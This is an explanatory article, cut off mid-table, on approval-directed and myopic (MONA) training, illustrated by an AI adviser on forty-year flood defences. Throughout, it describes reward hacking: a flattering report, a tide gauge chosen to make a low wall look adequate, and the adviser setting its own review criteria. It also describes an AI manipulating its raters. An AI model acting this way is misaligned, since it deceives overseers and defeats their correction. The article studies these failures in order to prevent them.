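# Training AI advisers on an overseer's present approval of long-term advice

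## What approval-directed training is and why long-term advice calls for it

Approval-directed training trains an AI system on an overseer's rating of each action at the time of the action, before anyone knows how it turns out. The overseer is a person or group, possibly using AI tools, and the rating is called approval. The usual alternative is to wait, measure what happened and reward the system for good results. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed approval-directed training in 2014, and researchers still argue about it and test versions of it.

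Approval-directed training matters most when the results of advice come too late to train on. For example, a coastal city might ask an AI which flood defences to build, and want them to last forty years. By the time anyone could grade the answer by its results, the system that gave it would be long obsolete. If the city wants a trained adviser, someone has to decide now what counts as good advice.

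### Rewards, horizons and reward hacking

In reinforcement learning (RL), a program tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Training does not usually aim at the largest immediate reward. It aims at the return, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as the sum of all the rewards to come, with distant ones counting for less:

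$$\text{return} = r_1 + \gamma \, r_2 + \gamma^2 \, r_3 + \dots$$

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. If a step lasts a year and γ is 0.95, a reward forty years further on counts about 13% as much as one today. If γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts. The textbook's example is a drone that serves users on the ground and is low on battery. Hovering over the densest crowd earns the most reward now, but flying off to charge may earn more in the end. Training on the return can teach the drone to go and charge.

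Here, a step is the behaviour that receives one rating. The optimization horizon is the number of steps over which training credits an action with the rewards that follow it. Ordinary RL credits each action with all the later rewards in the episode (one full run of the task). Myopic training has a horizon of one step, so the drone would get no credit for the users it serves after charging. It could still learn to charge, but it would rely on the foresight of an overseer who understood batteries and rated the trip highly when the drone set out.

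Training on human ratings is already routine, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard method. Developers first teach a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between responses and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, they adjust the first model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. People judge each response as a whole, generally when they read it and without knowing what would happen if someone followed it. A chatbot trained this way on single answers is therefore already close to being approval-directed. The difference starts to matter when a system acts over many steps, or when developers could reward results instead.

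Lambert calls the reward in this recipe a proxy at best, and proxies can lead to reward hacking, which is behaviour that earns a high reward but that the designer would not want if they understood it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on combining myopic training with far-sighted approval, divides reward hacking into two kinds. Single-step reward hacking is one undesired action that receives a high rating, as when a chatbot tells users what they already believe and they rate it highly for that. Multi-step reward hacking is an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps working together to earn its high total reward.

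The flood adviser could use either a single-step or a multi-step hack. A report that flatters the mayor's favourite scheme would be a single-step hack. In a multi-step hack, the adviser might first recommend that the city measure the sea at one sheltered gauge, which reads low, and five years later recommend a low, cheap wall that looks sound judged by the gauge's readings. Neither recommendation would have earned much reward without the other, and an overseer who rates them five years apart may never connect them.

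### Christiano's proposal

Christiano set out the idea in *Approval directed agents* (2014), using the example of a human, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action if Hugh considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. In one version, Arthur predicts the rating from 0 to 1 that Hugh would give an action if he had a few hours to decide. Hugh doesn't have to rate every action, because Arthur can learn from his ratings of some actions to predict the rest.

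A goal-directed agent works from a description of good outcomes, and looks for actions that bring them about. Side by side, the two rules are:

$$\text{approval-directed:}\quad \max_a \; \mathbb{E}[\text{Hugh's rating of } a]$$

$$\text{goal-directed:}\quad \max_a \; \mathbb{E}[\text{value of what happens after } a]$$

If Hugh foresees consequences as well as the agent does, the two rules mostly pick the same action. They differ when the agent knows a way to get a high score that Hugh would object to. Steven Byrnes returned to the proposal in *Act based approval directed agents for IDA skeptics* (2026) and, following Abram Demski, explains the difference in terms of when the human judges. An agent that maximizes the verdict a human will eventually give has a reason to manipulate that human. If the human judges the plan today, a plan to brainwash him scores badly because he doesn't currently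 want that. But he still has to read the plan, and Christiano has conceded that an agent might optimize its proposals so that merely viewing them distorts the judgment.

Hugh also needs to know less to judge an action than to judge a whole future. In a follow-up essay, *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano imagines an AI choosing between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. To reward the right choice, Hugh only has to work out which box more probably holds the diamond, given the evidence the AI has and the time it has to think. Likewise, the city's overseer doesn't need to know the sea level in 2066, but still has the difficult task of knowing everything the adviser knows about it and weighing that knowledge at least as well as the adviser does.

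Christiano's best-known argument for the design is that it fails gracefully. A goal-directed agent given slightly the wrong goal may work against its users and hide that it is doing so. If the overseer of an approval-directed agent, Hugh, is apathetic and only glances at proposals, the agent, Arthur, does lackadaisical work rather than pursuing a distorted version of Hugh's values with full force. Christiano says Hugh would quickly notice and fix the problem.

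That last step is the weak one for long-term advice. Sloppy code often shows up the same day, but a careless rating of a sea wall may go unnoticed until a storm comes, perhaps decades later, when people have built homes behind the wall. Graceful failure may mean here that the adviser does not scheme against the city, but it doesn't ensure that anyone catches the error in time.

The argument about lock-in applies better here. A goal-directed system with a wrong goal, or a bad way of handling tiny probabilities, might never correct it. An approval-directed system commits its designers to very little in advance, because when something unforeseen happens, it does what the overseer approves of at that time. If Hugh rates shutting down highly, Arthur shuts down, even if Arthur estimates that it could do more good by running. Over forty years the sea-level projections and the city's government will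 change, so an adviser that follows current judgment is much easier to work with than one that keeps its first-year priorities.

Christiano also expected the overseer and agent to improve together. Designers can start with a simple agent and a simple overseer and gradually strengthen both. The agent, Arthur, can advise the overseer, Hugh, on how to rate, or oversee a more powerful successor. By contrast, an overseer who judged outcomes directly would, at least in principle, need to be able to evaluate the entire future from the start.

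Approval-directed training limits the quality of an agent's decisions. Arthur, the agent, takes an action only if it looks good to both him and Hugh, the overseer, so the decisions are only as good as the weaker of the two. An approval-directed chess player makes the moves that Hugh thinks are good, whether or not they win. Christiano replied that the Hugh in the definition is hypothetical and can think for a very long time about each decision, examine it in fine detail, and use powerful computers and many assistants.

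This reply works better for an imagined Hugh than for a real one. Christiano came to prefer learning from actual ratings, and *Abstract approval-direction* acknowledges that this reduces reflection to something like a week of a person working with existing AI systems. Christiano called it "a big open question" whether that would leave the person well enough informed. Byrnes is more pessimistic, arguing that a supervisor cannot rate a plan for exotic nanotechnology without understanding its terms, and does not believe Christiano's workarounds would succeed. Christiano was even more concerned about whether anyone can build an intelligent agent of this kind without goals forming inside it.

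### Why advice about decades forces the choice

Training on results works well when they come in quickly. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a forecasting model on more than 2,100 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The model searched for evidence published before each question's cutoff and gave a probability. Its reward came from the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between the probability and what happened. Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, improved by 30 to 40%, and the model finished ahead of four frontier models in the same test, including Claude Opus 4.5.

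To train an adviser on flood defences the same way in 2026, with 2,100 results measured after forty years, the trainers would need 2,100 well-documented decisions from 1986 or earlier. Even if somebody assembled them, those decisions would reflect the climate science and building costs of the 1980s, and the adviser would learn to defend cities as they were then.

The results would also be poor evidence about the advice. Outcome rewards are often noisy as well as late, as *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) points out: a lucky guess can prove correct and a well-supported forecast wrong. With floods the luck is easy to calculate. A flood that has a 1% chance of happening in any year has a 67% chance of staying away for forty years. Two in three of the cities that left themselves open to such a flood would thus finish with a clean record, and a reward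 based on outcomes would credit their advisers with the money saved. (Rising seas worsen the odds over time, but a lot of luck remains.)

Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) makes the general case for judging AI systems without relying on outcomes. Ought, which was then building an AI research assistant, places machine-learning systems on a spectrum. At one end, developers adjust the whole system until its final results are good. At the other, they build it from steps that people can understand, and supervise those steps. Ought describes gathering outcome data for policy and for forecasts over decades as "somewhere between expensive and impossible". The danger is that AI becomes good at predicting consequences thirty minutes ahead but is of little help in predicting them thirty years ahead.

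Ought gives an example close to the flood adviser. A business adviser trained on outcomes would learn the trades and hiring decisions that look good in hindsight, while a process-based one would learn to imitate actions that look good to a human supervisor before they are taken, with AI tools helping the supervisor evaluate them thoroughly. Ought also argues, on safety grounds, that a capable system will eventually compromise sensors or corrupt institutions if that raises its score more easily than good work does. The sheltered tide gauge is a small example of this.

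People trust many conclusions they have not checked against results. Ought mentions the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them. The example only partly supports Ought's case, because engineers usually understand a part from having watched similar parts work or break, so their judgment of a process draws on earlier outcomes. Flood planners have that kind of experience with concrete and pumps, but far less with how a city grows behind a wall while the sea rises faster than before.

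In 2022 Ought considered it an open question whether training on process or on outcomes would win. Training on checkable outcomes has since grown fast, and Lambert reports that RL accounts for a growing share of the compute behind frontier models. This training helps in mathematics and programming, where a program can grade the answer, but it provides no way to grade forty-year plans. Because of this growth, the strongest models a city could start from have probably already had a good deal of outcome training.

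Simulation can provide outcome rewards early. Princeton Engineering's *AI technique boosts climate change defenses* (2025) describes how researchers from Princeton and Rutgers used it to plan Manhattan's defences. They simulated planners' decisions every ten years up to 2100, with roughly 80,000 scenarios of sea-level rise, and scored each strategy by the cost of the defences plus the estimated flood damage. A 10 million dollar wall that allows 50 million in damage scores worse than a 30 million dollar wall that allows 15 million. The study itself, *Reinforcement learning–based adaptive strategies for climate change adaptation* (2025), reports that the RL strategy for raising seawalls over time cut expected net cost by 6 to 36% against conventional methods under moderate emissions, and by 9 to 77% under high emissions. Letting the strategy also flood-proof buildings or move people away saved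 a further 5% and 15%.

These savings are large, but they are simulated. Someone first had to decide what to count as damage and how fast the ice sheets might melt, which one of the study's authors says is controversial among planners. Any error in those choices becomes an error in the reward. A city would be foolish to ignore such a simulator, but using one moves the present judgment into the simulator's assumptions, where an overseer may find it harder to see.

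### The city and its adviser

Suppose the city's adviser makes a recommendation every five years for forty years, and each recommendation counts as one step. It may advise raising the wall, building a barrier, flood-proofing homes or helping residents leave. A panel of engineers, planners and residents, with its own AI tools, rates each recommendation before the city acts on it, and those ratings are used to train the adviser.

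England's Environment Agency, in *Taking an adaptive approach* (2023), describes a flood plan for London and the Thames Estuary that it reviews every five years and updates every ten. The agency and its partners are to choose the future of the Thames Barrier by 2040 and have the chosen option in place by 2070, so up to thirty years could pass between the decision and the first storm that tests it.

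London also gives an idea of how well present approval holds up over time. The Environment Agency published its plan in 2012. Its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* records that by 2023 it had moved the deadline for upgrading defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050, and the deadline for the barrier decision from 2050 to 2040. It had also halved its projection of lost intertidal habitat, from 1,200 hectares to 598. It no longer favoured two of the options for the barrier and kept all of them open, because their costs and benefits had become much closer. Specialists working carefully had to move major dates by ten and fifteen years after about a decade, and they could do so cheaply because nobody had started building.

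Anyone who builds or judges such an adviser needs to know how much depends on the panel. If the advice can be no better than the weaker of the adviser and the panel, and the panel cannot see much past 2040, training may only teach the adviser to restate the panel's opinion in better prose. They also need to know what short-sighted training still achieves. Withholding credit for later rewards removes the incentive to tamper with the gauge now for the sake of the wall later. But one recommendation can commit the city for forty years. If that recommendation is bad and the panel likes it, the hack takes a single step, and Farquhar and colleagues say their method cannot prevent single-step hacks.

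## Choosing what the overseer rates and how

Before anyone trains the flood adviser, the city has to decide what question its panel will answer. A workable one is "How good is this recommendation, given everything we can foresee today?" This still asks the panel to judge consequences. In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano says that the overseer, Hugh, should rate one action above another whenever he expects it to turn out better.

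### Real and predicted ratings

The panel can rate recommendations itself, or the adviser can act on a prediction of what the panel would say. Christiano's original agent does the second, predicting what Hugh would answer after a few hours' thought. Predictions take little time to produce. A panel that meets once a month might rate a few dozen recommendations a year, while an adviser comparing thousands of wall heights and building dates needs a rating for each.

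Since the thinking is imaginary, it might seem better to imagine more of it. *Approval directed agents* warns that a person who thought for a very long time might come to care less about the real world, or decide that they were living in a simulation. A few hours at a desk is closer to real life and easier to predict. (The warning sits awkwardly with Christiano's other argument, that a hypothetical Hugh can make up for his limits by thinking for as long as he likes.)

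Predicted ratings can also be wrong, and the agent may not notice. Christiano proposes having Arthur sometimes consult the real Hugh when the stakes are high, even if Arthur already knows the answer, because this would also reveal cases where Arthur only thinks he knows it. The city could use predicted ratings to draw up a shortlist, then have the real panel rate anything it might act on.

There is little experimental evidence on how much worse agents perform when ratings are predicted. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, used a small grid puzzle in which an agent can cheat by blocking a camera, and replaced exact ratings with ratings from trained classifiers. The best version never cheated, but it showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with exact ratings. Most of that gap may be due to shorter training rather than prediction, since Heath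 trained this agent for 1,536 steps, whereas the original experiment with exact ratings ran for about a million.

### The bridge example

If Arthur could predict Hugh's ratings exactly, Hugh could give the best action 1 and everything else 0. Christiano uses a bridge to show what goes wrong when Arthur is uncertain. Arthur thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing under him, and also believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If the bridge is sound, crossing is the best action and gets the 1. If it isn't, the detour does. Arthur's expected ratings are:

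$$\text{cross: } 0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 0 = 0.99$$

$$\text{detour: } 0.99 \times 0 + 0.01 \times 1 = 0.01$$

Arthur drives across. He can learn from the ratings which action is best but not by how much, so he treats a needless detour as being just as bad as a fall into the river.

Now suppose Hugh scales his ratings to the stakes, with 1 for a safe crossing, 0.9 for the detour and −1000 for driving onto a bridge that collapses:

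$$\text{cross: } 0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-1000) = -9.01$$

$$\text{detour: } 0.9$$

Arthur takes the detour, and would cross only if he put the chance of collapse below about 1 in 10,000. With a 1% risk and a penalty of only −5, crossing would score 0.94 and Arthur would cross. At that risk, the penalty has to be worse than −9 for the detour to score higher.

This is awkward on a scale from 0 to 1. If Hugh rescales his three ratings to fit it, a collapse becomes 0, a safe crossing 1 and the detour 0.9999. The expected rating for crossing is then 0.99, only about 0.01 below the detour, and a prediction error of that size could lead Arthur to cross. A panel that worries about rare disasters needs a scale that can rate them far below ordinary outcomes, or a separate estimate of how bad the disaster would be.

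Christiano's other remedy is for Hugh to judge the decision by what Arthur knew. Hugh then rates crossing highly only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe, and marks down a gamble even if Hugh himself knows the bridge is safe. Christiano would use both remedies, and adds that they are easier to apply if Hugh can see what Arthur is thinking and which possibilities he is considering.

The same problem arises with flood plans. Suppose protecting a district costs 100 million dollars, a flood there would do 2 billion in damage, and the chance of one is 1% a year. As before, there is a 67% chance that no flood comes in forty years, so leaving the district unprotected will probably turn out cheapest. If the adviser expects a rating of 1 for whichever option turns out best, it will recommend building nothing, although the expected damage over those years is at least 660 million. Panel members can make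 the same mistake without knowing the future if they rate a plan by whether it will probably work out.

Some panels will not want to say how many times worse a flooded district is than an unnecessary wall. But scoring only the winner amounts to saying that the two are equally bad.

Comparisons can also fail to show how much is at stake. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a choice between a safe action worth nothing and a gamble with even odds of winning a prize or losing 10. Anyone ranking the outcomes puts the win first, the safe result second and the loss third, whether the prize is 1 or 1,000. But the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is more than 10. If people compare the two decisions instead, they switch to preferring the gamble once the prize exceeds 10, so the agent can learn from their choices when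 to gamble. A panel that works by comparison should therefore compare recommendations as decisions made today rather than finished futures.

### What people's ratings already contain

Experiments in which people trained simple agents by praise and criticism suggest that people do some of this unprompted, though most of the experiments are old and used small games. TAMER, a framework that Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, produces a simple approval-directed agent. The agent learns to predict the trainer's rating of each action and takes the action with the highest predicted rating, without considering the ratings that later actions might receive.

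Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, noticed that all earlier projects that trained agents on human reward had discounted future reward unusually heavily. Most used discount factors between 0.7 and 0.9, while designers who program the reward themselves rarely go below 0.9. Knox and Stone explain this by people's tendency to praise more than they criticise. An agent that maximises total praise can then collect more by repeating a loop that people praise than by reaching the goal, which ends the praise. In a maze experiment they describe in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, 66.7% of trainers created at least one such loop. A flood adviser trained on total approval might similarly learn to prolong a popular consultation.

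But short-sighted learning gives up some advantages of far-sighted learning. When Knox and Stone sent the agent back to the start each time it reached the goal, so that the praise never ended, far-sighted learning worked well. They also found evidence that far-sighted learning helped trainers convey where the goal was, not just the route to it. An agent that has learned where the goal is can cope with a changed maze and may find a better route than its trainer knows.

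In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested whether people rate an action on its own merits. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing forbidden squares, and scored each move from −50 to 50. Each participant first watched two runs in which the dog behaved badly, passably or well. In the third run, every dog took the same passable route, which was safe but roundabout. Participants who had seen the dog behave badly gave the first move of that run an average score of 9.8, compared with −18.3 from those who had seen it behave passably and −10.8 from those who had seen it behave well.

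People were rating improvement over what they had come to expect. The mathematical counterpart is the advantage of an action:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here Q is the return the agent can expect after taking action a in situation s, and V is the return it can expect from carrying on as usual. MacGlashan and colleagues built a learning algorithm, COACH, on this idea, but the algorithm has held up less well than the finding about people. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, later found that COACH can learn poor behaviour even from advantage ratings, and proved that a modified version converges.

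For a forty-year adviser, this means ratings drift. Advice that the panel rated highly in year five may get a lower rating in year twenty because the adviser has since improved. The city can steady the baseline by asking the panel to rate every recommendation against a named alternative, such as following the existing plan for another five years.

People also consider the future when they rate behaviour. Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 comparisons between short drives by a delivery van in a game, made by 50 people who had learned its rules and payoffs. The researchers tested whether people prefer the drive that collects more reward during the drive itself or the one with less regret, meaning the gap between the best return available and the best return still available after the action. Regret predicted the choices better, with a loss of 0.57 against 0.62 for reward. Lower is better, and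 blind guessing scores 0.69. The paper illustrates the difference with a car speeding towards a wall it has not yet hit and a car that has just escaped a crash with a scrape. The first has collected more reward so far, but few people would call it the better drive.

If ratings already include the future, an agent doesn't need to add up later ratings. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, show that a model trained on such preferences learns approximately how much worse each action is than the best one available, a quantity called the optimal advantage. The simplest correct way to use the model is to take the highest-rated action. Adding up the ratings over time wastes computation, and small errors can then lead the agent to end a task too early or never finish it. The paper applies this to chatbot training,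 where developers had treated each reply as if nothing came after it. That is harmless if the ratings measure advantage, but hard to justify if they measure immediate reward.

These results support the basic design of short-sighted training on far-sighted ratings, but they come from games whose payoffs the researchers had taught to everyone. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that people will be worse at recognising good decisions where they have less expertise, and nobody on the flood panel has experience with decisions that play out over forty years.

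*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested whether designers can change what people rate. Some participants judged which path had "better immediate outcomes" and others judged which reflected "better decision-making". With nine people in each group, the effects were small and only the first wording produced a significant shift, perhaps because people already leaned towards judging decisions. Training people to calculate regret worked better, but the effect disappeared when they moved to an unfamiliar game, apparently because they were tired. The city should probably train its panel on flood cases rather than rely on a well-worded form.

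Researchers have since applied the idea to language models. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) treats human feedback as a forward-looking comparison of what happened with imagined alternatives, and trains models on regret instead of reward.

### How large a step should be

The city also has to decide how much advice each rating covers. Farquhar and colleagues set two limits on the size of such a step. It should be no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, and it should be safely smaller than a step that could do unacceptable harm. They add that the second limit may be severe for strongly superhuman systems, though nobody knows how severe it would be.

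A step of advice can be easy for the overseer to read and still commit the city to too much at once. "Build the barrier at the river mouth" is a short sentence, but following it commits the city for decades. The city has to do less after each approval, because shortening the text doesn't reduce the commitment. It could buy the land first, or build the foundations and ask for a new rating before raising the wall.

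Steps can also be too small. A panel can't say much about one soil sample unless it knows what the sample is for, and every extra rating takes time. Christiano is more hopeful about small steps. In *Approval directed agents*, Hugh might rate how a chess program explores possible moves rather than the move it finally plays. The whole system could become much smarter than Hugh and might make decisions too subtle for him to understand. Christiano counts that as a feature, but it may be a problem for a city that has to defend its flood plan at a public inquiry.

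### When a whole plan is one step

Suppose the adviser delivers its forty-year plan as a single 300-page document and the panel gives it one rating. The plan contains eight rounds of decisions, but training treats it as one step. The sheltered tide gauge can appear on page 40 and the low wall on page 210, and the one rating rewards both. This turns a multi-step hack over five years into a single-step hack, which myopic training does not prevent.

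A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the common training method that Knox and colleagues describe, the model gets no reward until the last token, when it receives the rating for the whole answer. Training therefore credits the early pages for approval that the later pages helped to earn, and the model can learn to use page 40 of a document to prepare for page 210.

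To get protection back, the city has to divide the plan into pieces that the panel rates separately:

| Piece | Example | Question for the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The harbour gauge matches water levels on the open coast | Does the evidence support this, and is the gauge fit for setting wall heights? |
| Assumption | The sea rises half a metre by 2066 | Is this reasonable to plan on, and what fails if it is wrong? |
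| Option | Raise the wall now and keep land free to raise it again | Is this worth considering, and what is missing? |
| Choice | Raise the wall now instead of waiting five years | Is this the better decision, given the pieces already rated? |

Dividing the advice under headings is not enough. The adviser has to submit the gauge claim and receive its rating before it writes the wall option, and training must not pass the wall option's rating back to the gauge claim. The panel also has to look ahead when it rates the claim. The question in the table mentions wall heights because a gauge that is accurate about the harbour can still be useless for the coast. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce such far-sighted ratings, but all of them need a piece small enough to judge.

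When a plan is divided for rating, good pieces can still combine into a bad plan, as when the pumps and the barrier both depend on the same power station. Someone still has to rate the combination, which is again one large step, though the panel can now work from checked pieces. The adviser can also leave out a claim that would hurt its case, and that claim then goes unrated. Any piece the adviser does include can still be more persuasive than it deserves.

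The city may also lose good ideas, because some plans make sense only as a whole, and a panel that sees only the odd-looking first piece may give it a low rating. The adviser can explain what the piece is for, but Farquhar and colleagues caution that letting an agent argue for its actions can make single-step hacking more likely.

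## Setting the training objective so that later results earn no credit

Once the panel rates advice piece by piece, the city's trainers have to decide which of the adviser's choices each rating should reinforce. A high rating for the sea wall could reinforce only the recommendation to build it, or also the choice of tide gauge, five years earlier, that made the wall look adequate. The trainers make this decision by setting the training objective, the quantity they try to maximise.

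### Three objectives

Ordinary RL looks for a policy π, a rule that picks an action in every situation:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \Big( r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma \, r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-i} r_T\big] \Big)$$

Here i is the step number and T is the last step. At step i the adviser faces situation sᵢ, a is a possible action, and r(sᵢ, a) is its reward. The terms rᵢ₊₁ to r_T are the later rewards if the adviser keeps following π, and γ is the discount factor. 𝔼 is the probability-weighted average over possible outcomes, and arg max gives the action that makes the whole bracket largest. With five-year steps over forty years, T is 8, so the first recommendation gets credit for seven later ratings as well as its own.

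Myopic training sets γ to 0, and everything after the first term disappears:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \; r(s_i, a)$$

If r contained only immediate results, this would make a hopeless flood adviser, because defences cost money now and pay off later. MONA keeps the short objective and puts the foresight into the reward:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \Big( r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a) \Big)$$

The immediate reward r^I is whatever the action earns at once. The approval r^A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects, made without observing its results. Farquhar and colleagues note that the two can be hard to separate in practice and that a single number can combine them. The flood panel's rating already does this, because the panel judges how good a recommendation is given everything it can foresee. A trainer who then subtracted the cost of the wall as a separate immediate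 reward would count that cost twice.

An agent trained this way can still carry out long plans. Shah and Farquhar (2026) write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the agent keeps an incentive to pursue plans whose benefits the overseer can recognise and forecast.

### A two-year example

Suppose the city wants a review of the adviser's wall design before adopting it next year. The adviser can recommend an independent review or recommend that the city let it set the review's criteria. Independent engineers would find some real weaknesses, so the panel would rate the design at most 0.6 next year. If the adviser sets the criteria, it can make sure the design passes, and a panel that trusts the review would rate the design 0.95. The panel doesn't foresee this, and marks the second recommendation down a little only because the arrangement seems slightly improper.

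| Recommendation this year | Rating now | Best rating next year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission an independent review | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Let the adviser set the review's criteria | 0.6 | 0.95 | 1.55 |

Ordinary RL compares total ratings, so the adviser learns to set its own criteria. If training is myopic, only the immediate ratings of 0.7 and 0.6 count, and the adviser learns to recommend the independent review. The panel gives the same ratings in both cases, and myopic training doesn't depend on anyone noticing the trick.

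Rating every step does not by itself prevent later results from earning credit. Farquhar and colleagues make this point about process supervision, in which developers reward individual steps of a system's work. Developers often still train on those rewards with ordinary RL, so the system learns a process that looks good at each step and also sets up high rewards later.

Heavier discounting helps only if the discount factor γ is below about 0.29, where the two recommendations tie (0.7 + 0.6γ = 0.6 + 0.95γ). At 0.95, recommending the adviser's own criteria still scores higher, by 1.50 to 1.27.

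The protection also depends on the panel's slight distaste for letting the adviser set its own criteria. If the panel had welcomed the arrangement because it saved work, and rated it 0.75, myopic training would have taught the adviser to recommend it. Myopic training can also discourage good advice. The adviser may know of a type of failure that independent engineers usually miss, and its criteria may lead to a better wall that deserves the 0.95. Myopic training ignores next year's rating whether or not the design earned it, so the adviser learns to make the better recommendation only if the panel sees the benefit this year and rates it accordingly.

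### Which things the agent has an incentive to control

Farquhar and colleagues make the argument precise with causal influence diagrams, which *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses to work out what an objective encourages. Each diagram has a node for the agent's decision, utility nodes for the rewards the agent maximises, and nodes for everything else that matters. Arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop.

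Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, but they also affect the user's opinions, which affect later clicks, so the system may gain by changing those opinions. This is an instrumental control incentive, meaning that the agent can raise its reward by way of a variable, here the user's opinions. A diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a directed path leads from the decision, through the variable, to a utility node.

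An agent has an instrumental control incentive over something only if a causal path runs from the agent's decision, through that thing, to its score. A flood adviser would score better if storms missed the city, but it has no such incentive over storms because it cannot steer them. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) introduced this restriction because an earlier definition also counted things an agent could never bring about.

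Theorem 3.1 of the MONA paper applies the criterion to both kinds of training. Write a₁ for this year's recommendation, s₁ for the situation it directly creates, s₂ for next year's situation and r₂ for next year's reward. (The diagram numbers situations after the action, while the objectives above number them before it.) Under ordinary RL, next year's reward counts, so there is a path

$$a_1 \rightarrow s_1 \rightarrow s_2 \rightarrow r_2$$

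and the agent has an incentive to control everything on it. The same goes for every later year. Under MONA, only this year's rewards count, and the paths that end in a counted reward are

$$a_1 \rightarrow s_1 \rightarrow r^I_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad a_1 \rightarrow s_1 \rightarrow r^A_1$$

The agent therefore has an incentive to control the immediate situation, the immediate reward and the present approval, but no incentive to control any later situation or reward. Its recommendation still affects next year, and the adviser may know exactly how, but nothing that happens next year adds to what this year's training maximises.

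The part of the theorem about MONA is more secure, because no choice of numbers can create an incentive where the diagram has no path. A path shows only that an incentive can exist, since its strength depends on the numbers. But the result holds only if the diagram matches the training. If the panel waited a year before giving its approval, the diagram would need an extra arrow from s₂ to this year's approval, and the adviser would again have an incentive to control next year's situation.

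Farquhar and colleagues state that a MONA agent still has an incentive to manipulate the source of approval, for instance by making a human rater believe an action will turn out well. The flood adviser therefore gains from overselling this year's recommendation, even though corrupting next year's review would earn it nothing.

Having no incentive to change something is also different from having an incentive to leave it alone. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) make this distinction about people's preferences in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, and it also applies to tide gauges. A myopic adviser has no reason to protect a good gauge for later decisions unless the panel rates the adviser for doing so.

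### What perfect approval would achieve

The MONA paper gives two further results for the case where approval is exactly right. Both use a value function v_π(s), the total immediate reward an agent can expect from situation s onwards if it follows policy π.

The better-known kind of perfection is an overseer who knows the best possible policy π\* and gives each action an approval equal to the expected value of where it leads:

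$$r^A(s_i, a) = \mathbb{E}\big[v_{\pi^*}(s_{i+1})\big]$$

MONA then produces an optimal policy. At each step, the agent maximises the immediate reward plus the best achievable future reward, which is the textbook rule for optimal behaviour (the Bellman equation). Short-sighted training therefore does not in itself limit how well an agent can perform.

But "optimal" here means optimal for the reward the trainers measure. Suppose that in the two-year example they use the panel's ratings as the immediate reward and add an approval that correctly predicts next year's best rating. The independent review scores 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3 and the adviser's own criteria score 0.6 + 0.95 = 1.55, so MONA trains the adviser to choose its own criteria, just as ordinary RL does. An overseer who perfectly predicts a flawed measure brings the multi-step hack back as a single step. In their gridworld, Farquhar and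 colleagues avoid this by computing approval from a policy that does the task as intended. A city would likewise have to ask its panel how safe the city will be, and keep the panel from guessing how highly a future panel will rate the work.

The other result needs only an expert. Let π be the expert's policy, and let approval equal the value of handing the next situation over to the expert:

$$r^A(s_i, a) = \mathbb{E}\big[v_{\pi}(s_{i+1})\big]$$

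MONA's policy then earns at least as much expected reward as the expert from every starting situation. Suppose a veteran planner usually raises the wall, which earns 0.5 now and 5.0 later if the planner stays in charge. Starting a barrier would earn 0.4 now and 5.4 later under the same planner. The wall totals 5.5 and the barrier 5.8, so the adviser recommends the barrier. By this measure, the adviser can never do worse than the planner's own choice, because that choice is always among the options. The adviser makes the same comparison at each later step, so the improvements can add up.

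Farquhar and colleagues describe this as one step of improvement on the expert, whereas imitation gives no improvement. This result is the more useful one for a city, which can find experienced planners but not optimal ones. But it assumes that approval equals the planner's true value function, and no planner has watched forty years of results from enough decisions to know that function.

The guarantee weakens in proportion to the errors in approval. If each approval may be wrong by up to 0.05 in either direction, an option as much as 0.1 worse than the planner's choice can look just as good. Over eight recommendations, the adviser could end up as much as 0.8 behind the planner. That might be tolerable if a good recommendation is worth 1, but a panel that is uncertain about decades of consequences will probably make larger errors.

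### Why the paper offers no general guarantee

Giving up safety for a longer horizon does not always earn an agent more reward. In Farquhar and colleagues' counterexample, an agent chooses once between two paths and then collects three rewards. In order, the rewards are 1, −10 and 100 on the upper path, and −1, 10 and −100 on the lower path.

| Horizon | Upper path | Lower path | Agent takes | Return over all three steps |
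|---|---|---|---|---|
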